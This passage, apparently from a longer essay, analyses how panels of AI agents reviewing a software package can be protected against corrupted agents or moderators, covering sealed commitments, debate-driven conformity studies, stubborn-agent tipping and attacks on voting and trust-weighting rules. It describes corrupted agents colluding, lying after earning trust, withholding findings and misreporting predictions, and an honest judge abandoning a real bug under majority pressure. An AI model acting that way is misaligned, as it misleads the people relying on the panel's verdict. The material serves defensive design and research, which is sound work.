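Sharing reasons did not help the Opus panel because the models left out the key step, a multiplication, from the explanations they sent to the mediator. The multiplication appeared only in their private reasoning, while the explanations mentioned things like "modest increases". Rowe and Wright's advice to circulate reasons works only if those reasons include what the answer is based on. Another round of discussion had not fixed the problem, but when Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panelist started within 6% of $550,000.

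In *Beyond Final Outcomes*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual claims through discussions to see which persisted. Five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, discussed 40 short news cases in several formats. Other models then split the agents' statements into single claims and scored how well each one persisted.

Two of the formats were versions of Delphi with different instructions for the moderator. In one, the moderator had to report supporting and opposing views, preserve rare ones, and avoid calling the majority correct. In the other, it had to compile the agents' points faithfully, merge only near-duplicates, and add nothing. The table compares both with free discussion, which had no moderator.

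| Format | Distinct claims per stage | Original news retained | New claims surviving to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 13.5 | 71.3% | 68.0% |
| Delphi, moderator balances views | 14.9 | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Delphi, moderator only compiles | 10.9 | 75.0% | 70.3% |

The agents expressed more distinct claims in the balancing version than in the compiling version, but they lost more of the original facts. In a package review, an instruction to represent every side could therefore lead agents to drop the one line of code that settles the question. Jiang and colleagues also changed the panelists' instructions between the two versions, so the moderator may not account for the whole difference. They measured whether claims survived, not whether the claims were true.

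Neither Lorenz and Fritz nor Jiang and colleagues report tests with a corrupted panelist or moderator. Their results show that even an honest moderator influences what a panel concludes, and a dishonest one could use that influence deliberately.

### Keeping software agents blind

Blindness is easier to enforce among software agents than among people, who can telephone each other. A language model works from its context, the text that a program supplies for that run, and the program can leave out the other agents' answers. The program also has to keep the agents from seeing each other's answers indirectly. If the ten agents share a memory file or a working folder, one may save its conclusion there and another may read it.

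Separate contexts are enough if one trustworthy operator runs every agent. If several organizations run them, a late agent might see the early answers before sending its own, or the aggregator might leak them. A cryptographic *commitment* prevents this by fixing every answer before any is revealed. The program running each agent joins the agent's name, its answer and a long random number into one text. It then publishes a short fingerprint of that text, computed with a standard calculation called a hash function. Once all ten fingerprints are public, each program reveals its answer and random number, and anyone can recompute the fingerprints and check them against the published ones.

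The fingerprint hides the answer because nobody can feasibly work backwards from it. It also commits the agent to that answer, because the agent cannot feasibly find a different answer with the same fingerprint. The random number is essential when the only possible answers are "safe" and "unsafe", because otherwise anyone could calculate both fingerprints and see which one matched. Including the agent's name stops another agent from copying the fingerprint and later presenting the copied answer as its own.

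An agent can still wait until the others have revealed their answers and then refuse to reveal its own. The company needs to set a rule for this in advance, such as counting every missing answer as "unsafe". A corrupted agent trying to get the package installed then makes installation less likely by withholding its answer, and one trying to block the package gains nothing, because it could have voted "unsafe" anyway.

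Commitments also limit what the facilitator can do. Once the answers are public, every agent can calculate the average, so a false average like the one Scheibe and colleagues sent their panel would no longer work. The company can also replace the facilitator with fixed code that counts the verdicts, calculates the median, and forwards the reasons word for word without names. Anyone with the same inputs can check the result by running the code. The code should shuffle the reasons separately for each reader, since models can give different summaries when the order of their inputs changes, and a fixed order would favour the same report every time.

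Fixed code can't shorten ten long reports or recognize that two of them make the same point in different words. It will also forward a corrupted agent's text unchanged, including any hidden instructions. A moderator could remove those instructions, but it could also remove an honest warning.

Sealed answers don't stop the two corrupted agents from agreeing on their answers beforehand, and they don't help if an instruction planted in the package has misled all ten agents. But they give the company a record of what each agent concluded before any other agent could influence it. If seven agents answered "unsafe" in the blind round and only three still do at the end, the company can have a person read the reasons that led the other four to switch before it installs the package.

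## What discussion does to a panel of AI agents

When agents answer blind, corrupted agents can't influence the honest ones, but the honest agents also can't learn what the others know. If agents have seen different evidence, a vote on their first answers can fail even when every agent is honest and reasons well. Discussion can bring the evidence together, but it also exposes each agent to the opinions of all the others.

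### Facts that no single agent holds

Social psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone shares favour a wrong option and the facts that favour the right one are scattered among the members. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave such tasks to groups of language models. In one task, four agents choose an evacuation site. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two each know half the reason to avoid the tunnel to East Town. North Hill is the right choice, but no agent can work that out alone.

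On three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion, so a vote on their first answers would almost always have failed. Discussion raised this to 23.3%, below the 73.3% for agents that had all the facts. Human groups improved from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups scored 30.1% and single agents with all the facts scored 80.7%. GPT-4.1 wrote most of these tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents rarely solved before discussion, so the results don't show how common such problems are in practice.

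The agents could use the missing facts once someone mentioned them. They failed because they settled on what they all knew and didn't ask what the others might have seen. People do something similar. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of human experiments in which groups spent much more time on shared facts than on facts that only one member knew.

### Seven judges and one round of debate

When all the agents see the same material, discussion can't bring out missing facts, so its other effects are easier to measure. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had a panel of seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 short programs were correct, and checked the panel's verdicts by running each program through a full set of tests.

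The judges first answered blind. In each of three debate rounds, every judge then saw the other six judges' latest verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and judged the program again. The verdicts carried no names and appeared in random order. These are the results for the 291 programs on which all seven judges gave readable answers in every round:

| Round | Unanimous decisions | Individual verdicts that changed | Correct majority decisions |
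|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | – | 91.8% |
| Debate 1 | 95.2% | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| Debate 2 | 98.6% | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| Debate 3 | 99.3% | 0.1% | 92.4% |

Unanimity rose by almost 60 points, and 93% of that rise came in the first debate round. The debate corrected two wrong decisions, which raised accuracy by less than one point. In a slightly larger set of 323 programs, 96.3% of the verdicts that changed in the first round moved towards the majority the judge had seen. One judge found a real bug, then dropped its objection because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

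The panel was harder to audit after debate. In the blind round, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of them. After three debate rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and all of those votes were unanimous. Shu treats this as the loss of a warning sign that had been present in two-thirds of the errors. But about 60% of all blind decisions had a dissenter, so dissent alone was a weak warning. Close votes were a better one. Across all 600 programs, the blind majority was right on 65.3% of four-to-three votes and 85.5% of the rest. After the second debate round, no four-to-three votes remained among the 291.

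### Why the judges changed their verdicts

Peer pressure looks like the obvious explanation, but Shu's control experiments support it only in part. Shu started again from the same blind answers and changed what the judges saw before their second verdict. The comparison covers 280 programs with readable answers in every condition:

| What the judges saw before answering again | Unanimous decisions |
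|---|---|
| Nothing yet (the blind round) | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| No other verdicts, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

When judges reconsidered their verdicts without seeing their peers' opinions, unanimity rose 79.6% as much as it did with full debate. When they saw only their peers' verdicts, without the reasoning, it rose 91.5% as much. Between 10.4% and 11.8% of verdicts changed in every condition, so seeing other judges' opinions hardly affected how many changed. It did affect which way they changed, because when Shu showed the judges random verdicts, 89.5% of the changes went towards the majority of those verdicts.

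Shu didn't include any corrupted judges, but the random verdicts suggest how a corrupted agent could exploit a debate. Some honest agents will change their answers on a second look anyway, and an attacker may be able to steer them with false votes alone. But the judges saw only short excerpts of each other's reasoning, so the experiment may understate the effect of full arguments.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated the same influences in a panel of five GPT-4o agents answering multiple-choice questions. On questions where the agents disagreed, 37% of answers changed when the agents reconsidered alone. Of the answers that did not change, 29.3% switched to another agent's answer when the agents saw each other's answers without reasons. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.2% of the time in the blind round. It was right 77.35% of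 the time both after private reconsideration and after the agents exchanged full reasoning, although the exchange used 57% more text.

Hao and colleagues also controlled how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. The agent was right 5.6% of the time when none did, 14.0% when one did, 61.2% when two did and 89.2% when three did. A lone agent with the right answer therefore had little influence, even though no other agent was trying to discredit it.

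An agent's explanation for changing its mind may also be misleading, because the agent may have settled on its new answer before writing the explanation. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3.5-9B and found that 65.4% of answer changes in debate were already fixed after the agent had read its peers' message but before it had written any reasoning, compared with 22.3% when the agent reconsidered without peers.

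Models don't conform equally on every task. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that could reliably solve the tasks alone conformed to a wrong group 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's experiments. Each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. In Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), models kept their original option in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons on questions of political and social opinion. In a package review, the agents that cannot tell whether the code is malicious are probably the most likely to conform, and a close vote may depend on them.

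### Correcting the panel after debate

Shu tested whether an outside check could still correct the panel after it had debated. The check ran each program on a fixed fifth of the tests, and its result replaced one judge's vote. Replacing each of the seven judges' votes in turn on each of the 291 programs gave 2,037 substitutions per round. In the blind round, eight substitutions changed the panel's decision, all from wrong to right, but no substitution changed it after the first, second or third debate round.

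Replacing one judge's vote can change a seven-judge majority only if the panel is split four to three. There were ten such splits in the blind round, two after one round of debate, and none after that. The eight corrections involved only two programs, each of which could be corrected by replacing any one of four judges. This is weak evidence that the check was valuable before debate, but there is much stronger evidence that debate removed the close votes it could have changed.

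A company could instead let the check overrule the panel, however large the majority. This restores the check's power but also lets it overturn correct decisions. When Shu let the check overrule only close votes, accuracy rose by 0.69 points on votes taken before debate, but after debate the check had nothing to overrule. When it could overrule any vote after debate, only a third of its reversals were right, and accuracy fell by 0.34 points.

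Shu also cites work by He and colleagues in which a model read a whole debate and decided whether to overturn the majority. Only 42.7% of its reversals were right, and it lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. A more cautious program trained for this decision was right in 81.2% of its reversals. Overriding a majority after debate can therefore work, but asking another model to read the transcript is not a reliable way to do it.

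Shu's main results leave out more than half of the programs, because a program dropped out as soon as any judge gave an unreadable answer. One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses in the first debate round. The rise in unanimity was much the same when Shu excluded that judge. But the lost programs were more contested. In the blind round, the judges had split four to three on 31.1% of them, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The results therefore mostly describe easy cases. In a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, unanimity also rose, from 73.8% to 97.2% after one round.

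### Suspicion and trust

A panel needs to reject false reports without ignoring a true report that only one agent can make. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes separate experiments on these two abilities.

In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent didn't know that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%.

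The second experiment used hidden profile tasks. Groups of four agents discussed two options and then voted. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, and discussion usually failed to overcome them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time, but groups of other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance (50%). Single agents with all the facts were right almost every time.

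Anthropic argues that making agents more suspicious in general would fix one problem but worsen the other. In the package example, agents that distrust unsupported claims may ignore the only agent that found the malicious code, but if they readily trust such claims, they may believe a corrupted agent that says it examined the code and found it harmless.

The experiments don't measure this trade-off directly, because no hidden profile group contained a liar. Mythos 5 also did best on both tests, so a more capable model can apparently improve at one without getting worse at the other. Anthropic suggests making trust depend on the circumstances, as courts do when they discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but still protect a lone witness.

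### How many agents it takes to tip a group

In August 2026, news outlets covered a *Science Advances* study reporting that large groups of agents could reach agreement without being told to (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). An earlier version of the study is De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it every other agent's choice, and asked it to choose again.

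For nearly all the models, one formula gave the probability that an agent would choose the first option:

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)]

Here *m* is the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly the model follows the majority. At *β* = 0, the agent chooses at random. At *β* = 2, it joins a 60% majority about 69% of the time and an 80% majority about 92% of the time, so small leads tend to grow. Llama 3 70B agents could reliably agree in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested.

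These agents had no evidence to consider, so following the majority cost them nothing. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used real opinions, on which models often have a preference. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions, and added "stubborn" agents that never changed their position. The formula needed one more term, *h*, for the model's own preference:

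*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

If *β* is large enough and *h* small enough, a group can get stuck on the position it would otherwise reject. At *β* = 2, the theory predicts this can happen if an agent facing an evenly split group would choose its preferred position less than about 74% of the time.

The share of stubborn agents needed to tip a group varied widely. For some pairs, less than 10% was enough to tip groups of 50 or more. In one example, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones, and the group kept its new position after they left. On another question, even 225 stubborn agents couldn't permanently change a group of 50. The agents saw only a list of names and positions, with no reasons and no record of their own previous choice. This probably made them easier to sway than agents that had examined evidence.

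In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) found less lasting damage in groups of 12 agents deciding whether to dismiss security alerts. After the researchers removed or replaced six attackers, the honest agents' average behaviour moved back towards its earlier level. Showing the agents each other's reasons reduced the attackers' influence in some tests. In another test, it made the agents more likely to dismiss alerts even without an attack, and the group crossed the researchers' threshold for capture sooner. The experiment used one small model, and its instructions rewarded agents for matching each other.

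A stubborn agent's influence also depends on who listens to it. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applies the Friedkin–Johnsen model of human opinion to AI agents. In each round, an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its original opinion, its current one and its neighbours' opinions. If the honest agents give no lasting weight to their original opinions, one agent that never moves will eventually bring everyone in its connected group to its own view. The honest agents in the Delphi example would likewise end up at the corrupted agents' 0% if the rounds continued.

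Agents that keep some attachment to their original opinions don't collapse in this way. The first column of figures below applies the formulas of Abedini and colleagues to ten agents, one of them completely stubborn. It assumes that each honest agent's final opinion depends equally on its original view and its neighbours. The second column shows how often, in their experiments, one attacker in a group of six turned an honest agent's correct answer into a wrong one. These results are averaged over six models and cover only questions that the honest agents all got right without an attacker.

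| Attacker's position | Calculated weight in the group's average opinion | Correct answers turned wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre, relaying all communication | 55% | 65% |
| In a group where everyone hears everyone | 19% | 33% |
| At the edge, heard only by the centre | 14% | 24% |

The attackers had instructions to keep defending a wrong answer, and the honest agents could discuss the questions but not look anything up. The model still fitted the agents' changing opinions closely. Adding honest agents or making them more stubborn generally helped, although stubborn agents also find it harder to reach legitimate agreement.

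Abedini and colleagues also had the system's owner tell the agents how far to trust each other, based on ten practice questions. Trust scores that are never updated can be worse than none, because an attacker can answer the practice questions correctly and lie later. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, this attacker's success rate was 95%, compared with 9% for an ordinary attacker without trust scores. Updating the scores with random checks during the real task lowered the rate to 15%.

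### Verifying before discussion

The company should record the agents' answers and run any outside checks before the agents see each other's verdicts or reconsider their own. It can allow discussion afterwards, but it shouldn't count the resulting agreement as ten independent opinions. Limiting the debate to one round would preserve little of the disagreement, because most of it disappeared in the first round in Shu's panel.

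This order offers less protection when agents see different parts of the evidence. If the signs of password theft are split between two files that different agents read, all ten may answer "safe" in the blind round. A rule that sends only close votes for checking would miss the package, and if discussion is forbidden, the agents would never combine what they saw in the two files.

The agents could share their findings before they share their verdicts. Each would list the files it examined and quote the relevant lines, and a simple program would check the quotations and pass them to everyone. This lets a lone honest agent prove its claim and makes invented quotations easy to detect. It doesn't expose a corrupted agent that finds malicious code and doesn't report it. If two agents may be corrupted, the company has to give every file to at least three agents, so that at least one honest agent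 reads it.

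## Voting on a fixed set of answers

After each agent answers "safe" or "unsafe", a vote can combine the answers without a summarizer. Every vote has a known weight, so the company can calculate how many corrupted agents it would take to change the result.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a group chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is more than one half, and one voter's being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is. Under these assumptions, a majority of a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. (The theorem compares groups with odd numbers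 of voters, to avoid ties.)

In the package example, *p* is 70%. Ten honest agents produce six or more right answers 85.0% of the time and split five to five 10.3% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Corrupted agents that always vote for the wrong answer reduce this quickly:

| Corrupted agents among the ten | Majority is right | Majority is right if only the honest agents vote |
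|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 82% | 90% |
| 2 | 68% | 87% |
| 3 | 49% | 87% |
| 4 | 27% | 84% |

With two corrupted agents, the panel does slightly worse than one honest agent working alone. Of the 22-point drop, three points come from losing two honest votes and 19 from the two hostile votes.

Adding agents helps if the attacker cannot add any corrupted ones. With 18 honest agents and the same two corrupted ones, the majority is right 90% of the time again. If the attacker's share stays at a fifth, so that four of the 20 agents are corrupted, the majority is right only 74% of the time. If more than two-sevenths of the agents (about 29%) are corrupted, fewer than half of all votes are right on average, so enlarging the panel makes it less accurate.

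The theorem's assumptions are hard to satisfy even without an attacker. A blind round stops agents from influencing each other, but their errors can still coincide because they read the same evidence. Suppose some packages come with a forged security audit that fools most agents. The agents may be right 70% of the time across all packages, but their mistakes cluster on the packages with forged audits. Among those packages alone, their mistakes may be independent, but each agent is more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

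### What the margin shows

A vote is *pivotal* if changing it would change the outcome. Corrupted agents affect the outcome only when their votes are pivotal as a group. With two possible answers, this depends on the honest agents' margin, which is their votes for the leading answer minus their votes for the other. If *f* corrupted agents all vote against the leader, they reduce its margin by *f*. They can reverse the result if the honest margin is smaller than *f* and force a tie if it equals *f*, but they can't change the outcome if it is larger.

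With eight honest agents and two corrupted ones, the possibilities are:

| Honest votes, right to wrong | How often | Result after two more wrong votes |
|---|---|---|
| 6–2 or wider | 55.2% | The right answer wins |
| 5–3 | 25.4% | A tie, which the coin settles |
| 4–4 | 13.6% | The wrong answer wins |
| 3–5 or worse | 5.8% | The wrong answer wins, as it would have anyway |

Capture in the strict sense happens only when the split is 5–3 and the coin lands on the wrong answer, which is about 13% of cases.

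The company sees the vote totals but doesn't know which votes are honest. It can be sure that most honest agents support the winner if the winner's margin is more than *f*. With at most two corrupted agents, a 7–3 result is enough, because even if both of them voted for the winner, the honest agents favoured it five to three. A 6–4 result could mean that the honest agents were split four to four.

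Replacing a vote changes the margin twice as much as adding one, because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If an attacker converts two otherwise honest agents, a 7–3 result becomes 5–5. To know that the outcome would have been the same with no agents corrupted, the company needs a margin of more than 2*f*, which here means at least 8–2.

The company could use this by installing a package only if at least seven agents vote "safe". Two corrupted agents could then get a malicious package installed only if at least five of the eight honest agents also voted "safe" by mistake. That happens 5.8% of the time, compared with 32% under simple majority. But the same two agents could block 74% of safe packages by voting "unsafe", and even ten honest agents would block 35% of them. The stricter rule is therefore most useful when a person can review the packages that fall short.

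### Three or more options

A third option makes this margin unreliable because honest agents who agree on the main point can split their votes. Suppose the agents can also recommend running the package in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot reach the company's data. Each agent votes for one option, the one with the most votes wins, and ties go to the more cautious option.

| Order of preference | Honest agents | Corrupted agents |
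|---|---|---|
| Install, sandbox, block | 2 | 2 |
| Sandbox, block, install | 3 | 0 |
| Block, sandbox, install | 3 | 0 |

"Install" wins with four votes against three each for "sandbox" and "block", although six of the eight honest agents consider it the worst option. If the company had asked only whether to install the package normally, the agents would have rejected it six to four.

One agent that prefers "block" can prevent this by voting for "sandbox" instead. "Install" and "sandbox" then tie at four votes each, and "sandbox" wins as the more cautious option. The agent gets its second choice instead of its last by misreporting its first choice. A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can ever gain by misreporting its view or preference, so this voting rule is not strategyproof.

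Changing the voting rule cannot fully solve the problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this in the 1970s for rules that turn voters' rankings into a single winner without using chance, and under which at least three options can win. Any such rule either makes one voter a dictator or is open to strategic voting. *Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation* (2017) explains that, in some situations, a voter can then get a better result from a strategic vote than a sincere one while everyone else votes sincerely. The theorem doesn't establish how often those situations arise. Walsh (2023), in *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin*, describes one way around the theorem, which is to pick a voter at random and adopt that voter's choice.

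### When a sincere vote is the best vote

Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, because an agent that wants the verdict to be "unsafe" can't make that verdict more likely by voting "safe". The same reasoning applies when votes have different weights. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, prove that sincere voting is never worse than insincere voting under weighted majority rules that cannot produce a tie.

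A median can also be strategyproof when the possible outputs lie on a line. Suppose each agent gives the package a risk score from 0 to 100, and the company uses the fifth-lowest of the ten scores. If the output is 62, an agent that believes the risk is 80 cannot raise the output by reporting 100, because its score is already above 62. Reporting a score below 62 could only lower the output, moving it further from 80.

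This argument requires *single-peaked* preferences, where each participant has a favourite point and likes an output less the further it is from that point in either direction. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a family of median rules is strategyproof under this condition. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) note in *Obvious group manipulations in voting* that no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits all its members either.

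These results assume that voters know which outcome they want. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) considers voters whose preference depends on a fact they cannot observe, such as whether the package is malicious. Such a voter should consider only the case where its vote changes the outcome, and being in that case may be evidence about that fact.

Suppose the company installs a package only if all ten agents vote "safe", and one agent has found a problem. Its vote changes the result only if the other nine all vote "safe". If each finding is right 70% of the time and half of all packages are safe, nine "safe" findings against one "unsafe" finding put the odds at nearly 880 to 1 that the package is safe. An agent that wants the correct result therefore has a reason to ignore its own finding. If every agent reasons this way, the company may install a malicious package even though several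 agents found problems with it. Majority voting reduces this risk because a vote changes the result only when the others are almost evenly split, so their findings nearly cancel out.

### Why strategyproof rules don't stop corrupted agents

A strategyproof rule removes an honest participant's reason to misreport, but it doesn't stop a corrupted agent from voting for its target. If an attacker wants the package installed, its agents prefer the outcome "safe" and can vote for it under a strategyproof rule. The two agents that reduce the panel's accuracy from 90% to 68% never manipulate the vote in the theorem's sense, because they don't misreport their preferences. In the sandbox example, the corrupted agents also voted for the option they wanted, and the only misreport kept that option from winning.

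Arribillaga and colleagues study manipulation by coalitions. They call a manipulation *obvious* if a coalition can recognize it as profitable without knowing how anyone else will vote. When ten voters each name one option and the most popular wins, no coalition of fewer than five has an obvious manipulation. This doesn't rule out capture, because two corrupted agents can still win by voting for their target when the honest vote is close or split. If they also know the honest votes, they can use manipulations that would not otherwise be obvious.

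One rule in Arribillaga and colleagues' paper protects well against obvious manipulation but poorly against the corruption of one particular voter. That voter decides the outcome unless all the others agree on a different option. With ten voters and at least three options, no coalition of up to eight has an obvious manipulation. But if the designated voter is corrupted, the other nine must be unanimous to overrule it. Nine honest voters that are each right 70% of the time will all choose the right answer only about 4% of the time.

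The results most useful against capture, such as the margin calculation and the jury theorem with corrupted votes included, rely on counting votes and require no assumptions about motives. The median gives the same kind of protection. Suppose the eight honest agents give risk scores of 55, 60, 62, 66, 70, 74, 80 and 85. Whatever the two corrupted agents report, the fifth-lowest of the ten scores stays between 62 and 70. This limit comes from the number of honest scores on either side, so it would hold even if the attackers' preferences were not single-peaked.

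The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem matters more when agents have competing interests but nobody has hijacked them. If ten suppliers' agents vote on which supplier's product a company should buy, each may vote tactically to help its owner, so the company cannot assume their rankings are sincere. A strategyproof rule would make the votes easier to interpret, though an agent could still vote sincerely for a bad product.

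### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Majority voting can also fail when the best-informed agents are in the minority. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then selecting the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

In the main example, people vote on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly say yes and expect almost everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but many of them expect most people to say yes. Suppose 60% say yes, but people predicted 75% on average. "No" then has more support than people predicted, so the rule selects it.

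Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. On the general knowledge questions, people usually predicted that the votes would split fairly evenly, which gave the rule less opportunity to overturn the majority.

Prelec and colleagues warn that a respondent could help an option win by submitting a dishonestly low prediction of its support. Suppose a panel has eight honest agents and two corrupted ones. Seven honest agents vote "unsafe", while the other honest agent and both corrupted agents vote "safe", giving "safe" 30% of the votes. If all ten agents predict 35% for "safe", it is less popular than expected and loses. But if the corrupted agents predict 0%, the average prediction falls to 28%, so "safe" is more popular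 than expected and wins. In an ordinary vote, "safe" would have lost seven to three.

MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* says the method would be very hard to subvert. That is more plausible for a large crowd, where two predictions barely change the average, than for ten agents. Using the median prediction would defeat this particular attack, because eight of the ten predictions would still be 35%.

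Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions of how others will answer, and answers that prove more common than the group predicted. It encourages honesty in people who want a high score, but a corrupted agent that cares more about getting the package installed can answer dishonestly and accept a low score.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

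Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, developed two rules for language models that need no predictions from the agents. Their *Optimal Weight* rule gives more accurate agents more votes. If an agent is right with probability *x* on questions with *K* possible answers, its weight is:

*w* = ln[(*K* − 1)*x* / (1 − *x*)]

With two answers, an agent's weight is its *log-odds* of being right, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability of being right and its probability of being wrong. An agent that is right half the time has a weight of 0, one that is right 70% of the time has 0.85, and one that is right 90% of the time has 2.20. Ai and colleagues prove that no other rule is more accurate on average if the agents' errors are independent, their accuracies are known, and wrong answers have no systematic pattern. When all agents are equally accurate,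 as the honest agents are in the package example, the rule is the same as majority voting.

The agents' accuracies are usually unknown. Ai and colleagues estimate them by comparing the agents' answers to many questions, without needing the correct answers. Under their assumptions, accurate agents agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do.

Their other rule, *Inverse Surprising Popularity*, also uses these patterns of agreement. For each possible answer, it estimates how many votes the answer would have received if the agents had answered differently. It then selects the answer whose actual vote total exceeds this estimate by the most. In one example, two agents are always right and two guess between two answers. The new rule is always right in this case, while a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right seven times in eight, because the vote ties when both guessers are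 wrong.

Ai and colleagues also prove that a version of the original "surprisingly popular" rule that uses predictions calculated from past answers gives the right answer a smaller average lead than majority voting does. They argue that language models have less of the shared bias that the original rule corrects in people.

They tested both new rules on four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, with these results:

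| Task | Majority | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of two texts people prefer | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU, a four-option exam | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Predicting who will leave a maternal health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over majority voting were small, and on the exam the best single model beat every combination. Identifying that model would have required the correct answers, which the combination rules did not use. The gains were larger on exam questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer. Optimal Weight got 24.8% of these right, compared with 17.2% for majority voting and 18.7% for Inverse Surprising Popularity.

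Ai and colleagues assume that agents have no incentive to give wrong answers deliberately, so these results don't show how the rules perform under attack. Colluding agents could exploit the weights by earning a good record first. Suppose the two corrupted agents answer routine questions correctly 99% of the time, and the company estimates this accurately. Each then has a weight of about 4.60, and together they have 9.19. The eight honest agents have a combined weight of only 6.78, so the two corrupted agents can overrule them even when all eight agree. Abedini and colleagues found the same weakness in trust scores based on practice questions.

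Agents that copy each other could also inflate their estimated accuracy, because the method treats agreement as a sign of being right. The company can limit both attacks by capping each agent's weight. If no vote can count for more than twice an ordinary honest vote, two corrupted agents have at most the voting power of four ordinary honest agents. The cap makes the result somewhat less accurate when one agent really is much better than the rest.

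### What voting adds when nobody attacks

*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) compares several ways to end a debate and choose its answer. Groups of three, five or seven agents answered 100 questions from each of four datasets, and the researchers ran every test five times. The agents spoke in turn for up to five rounds, so they could read earlier answers before giving their own.

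Under the majority rule, debate stopped after any round in which more than half the agents agreed. Under the consensus rule, it stopped when all of them agreed, with a majority vote as the fallback. A third rule used entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread, and stopped once the spread was small enough. Another chose the answer with the highest average stated confidence. In the last, a GPT-5-mini judge scored the agents' arguments, unless they had all agreed in the first round. These are the results for five agents running on GPT-5-mini:

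| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro (ten options) | StrategyQA (yes or no) | CUAD (contracts, yes or no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 90.8% | 82.8% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| Majority | 90.8% | 83.2% | 77.2% | 79.8% |
| Consensus | 91.4% | 83.2% | 77.0% | 80.0% |
| Entropy | 91.0% | 83.2% | 77.0% | 80.0% |
| Stated confidence | 91.2% | 83.4% | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| Judge | 91.0% | 84.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |

Majority voting was at most 0.4 points more accurate than a single agent, and 3.6 points less accurate on the contract questions, while the agents generated three to four times as much text. If five agents were each right 82.8% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 96% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, the majority was right 83.2% of the time. The agents shared a model and read each other's answers, so this is a poor test of blind voting, but it shows that voting can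 add little when agents make the same mistakes.

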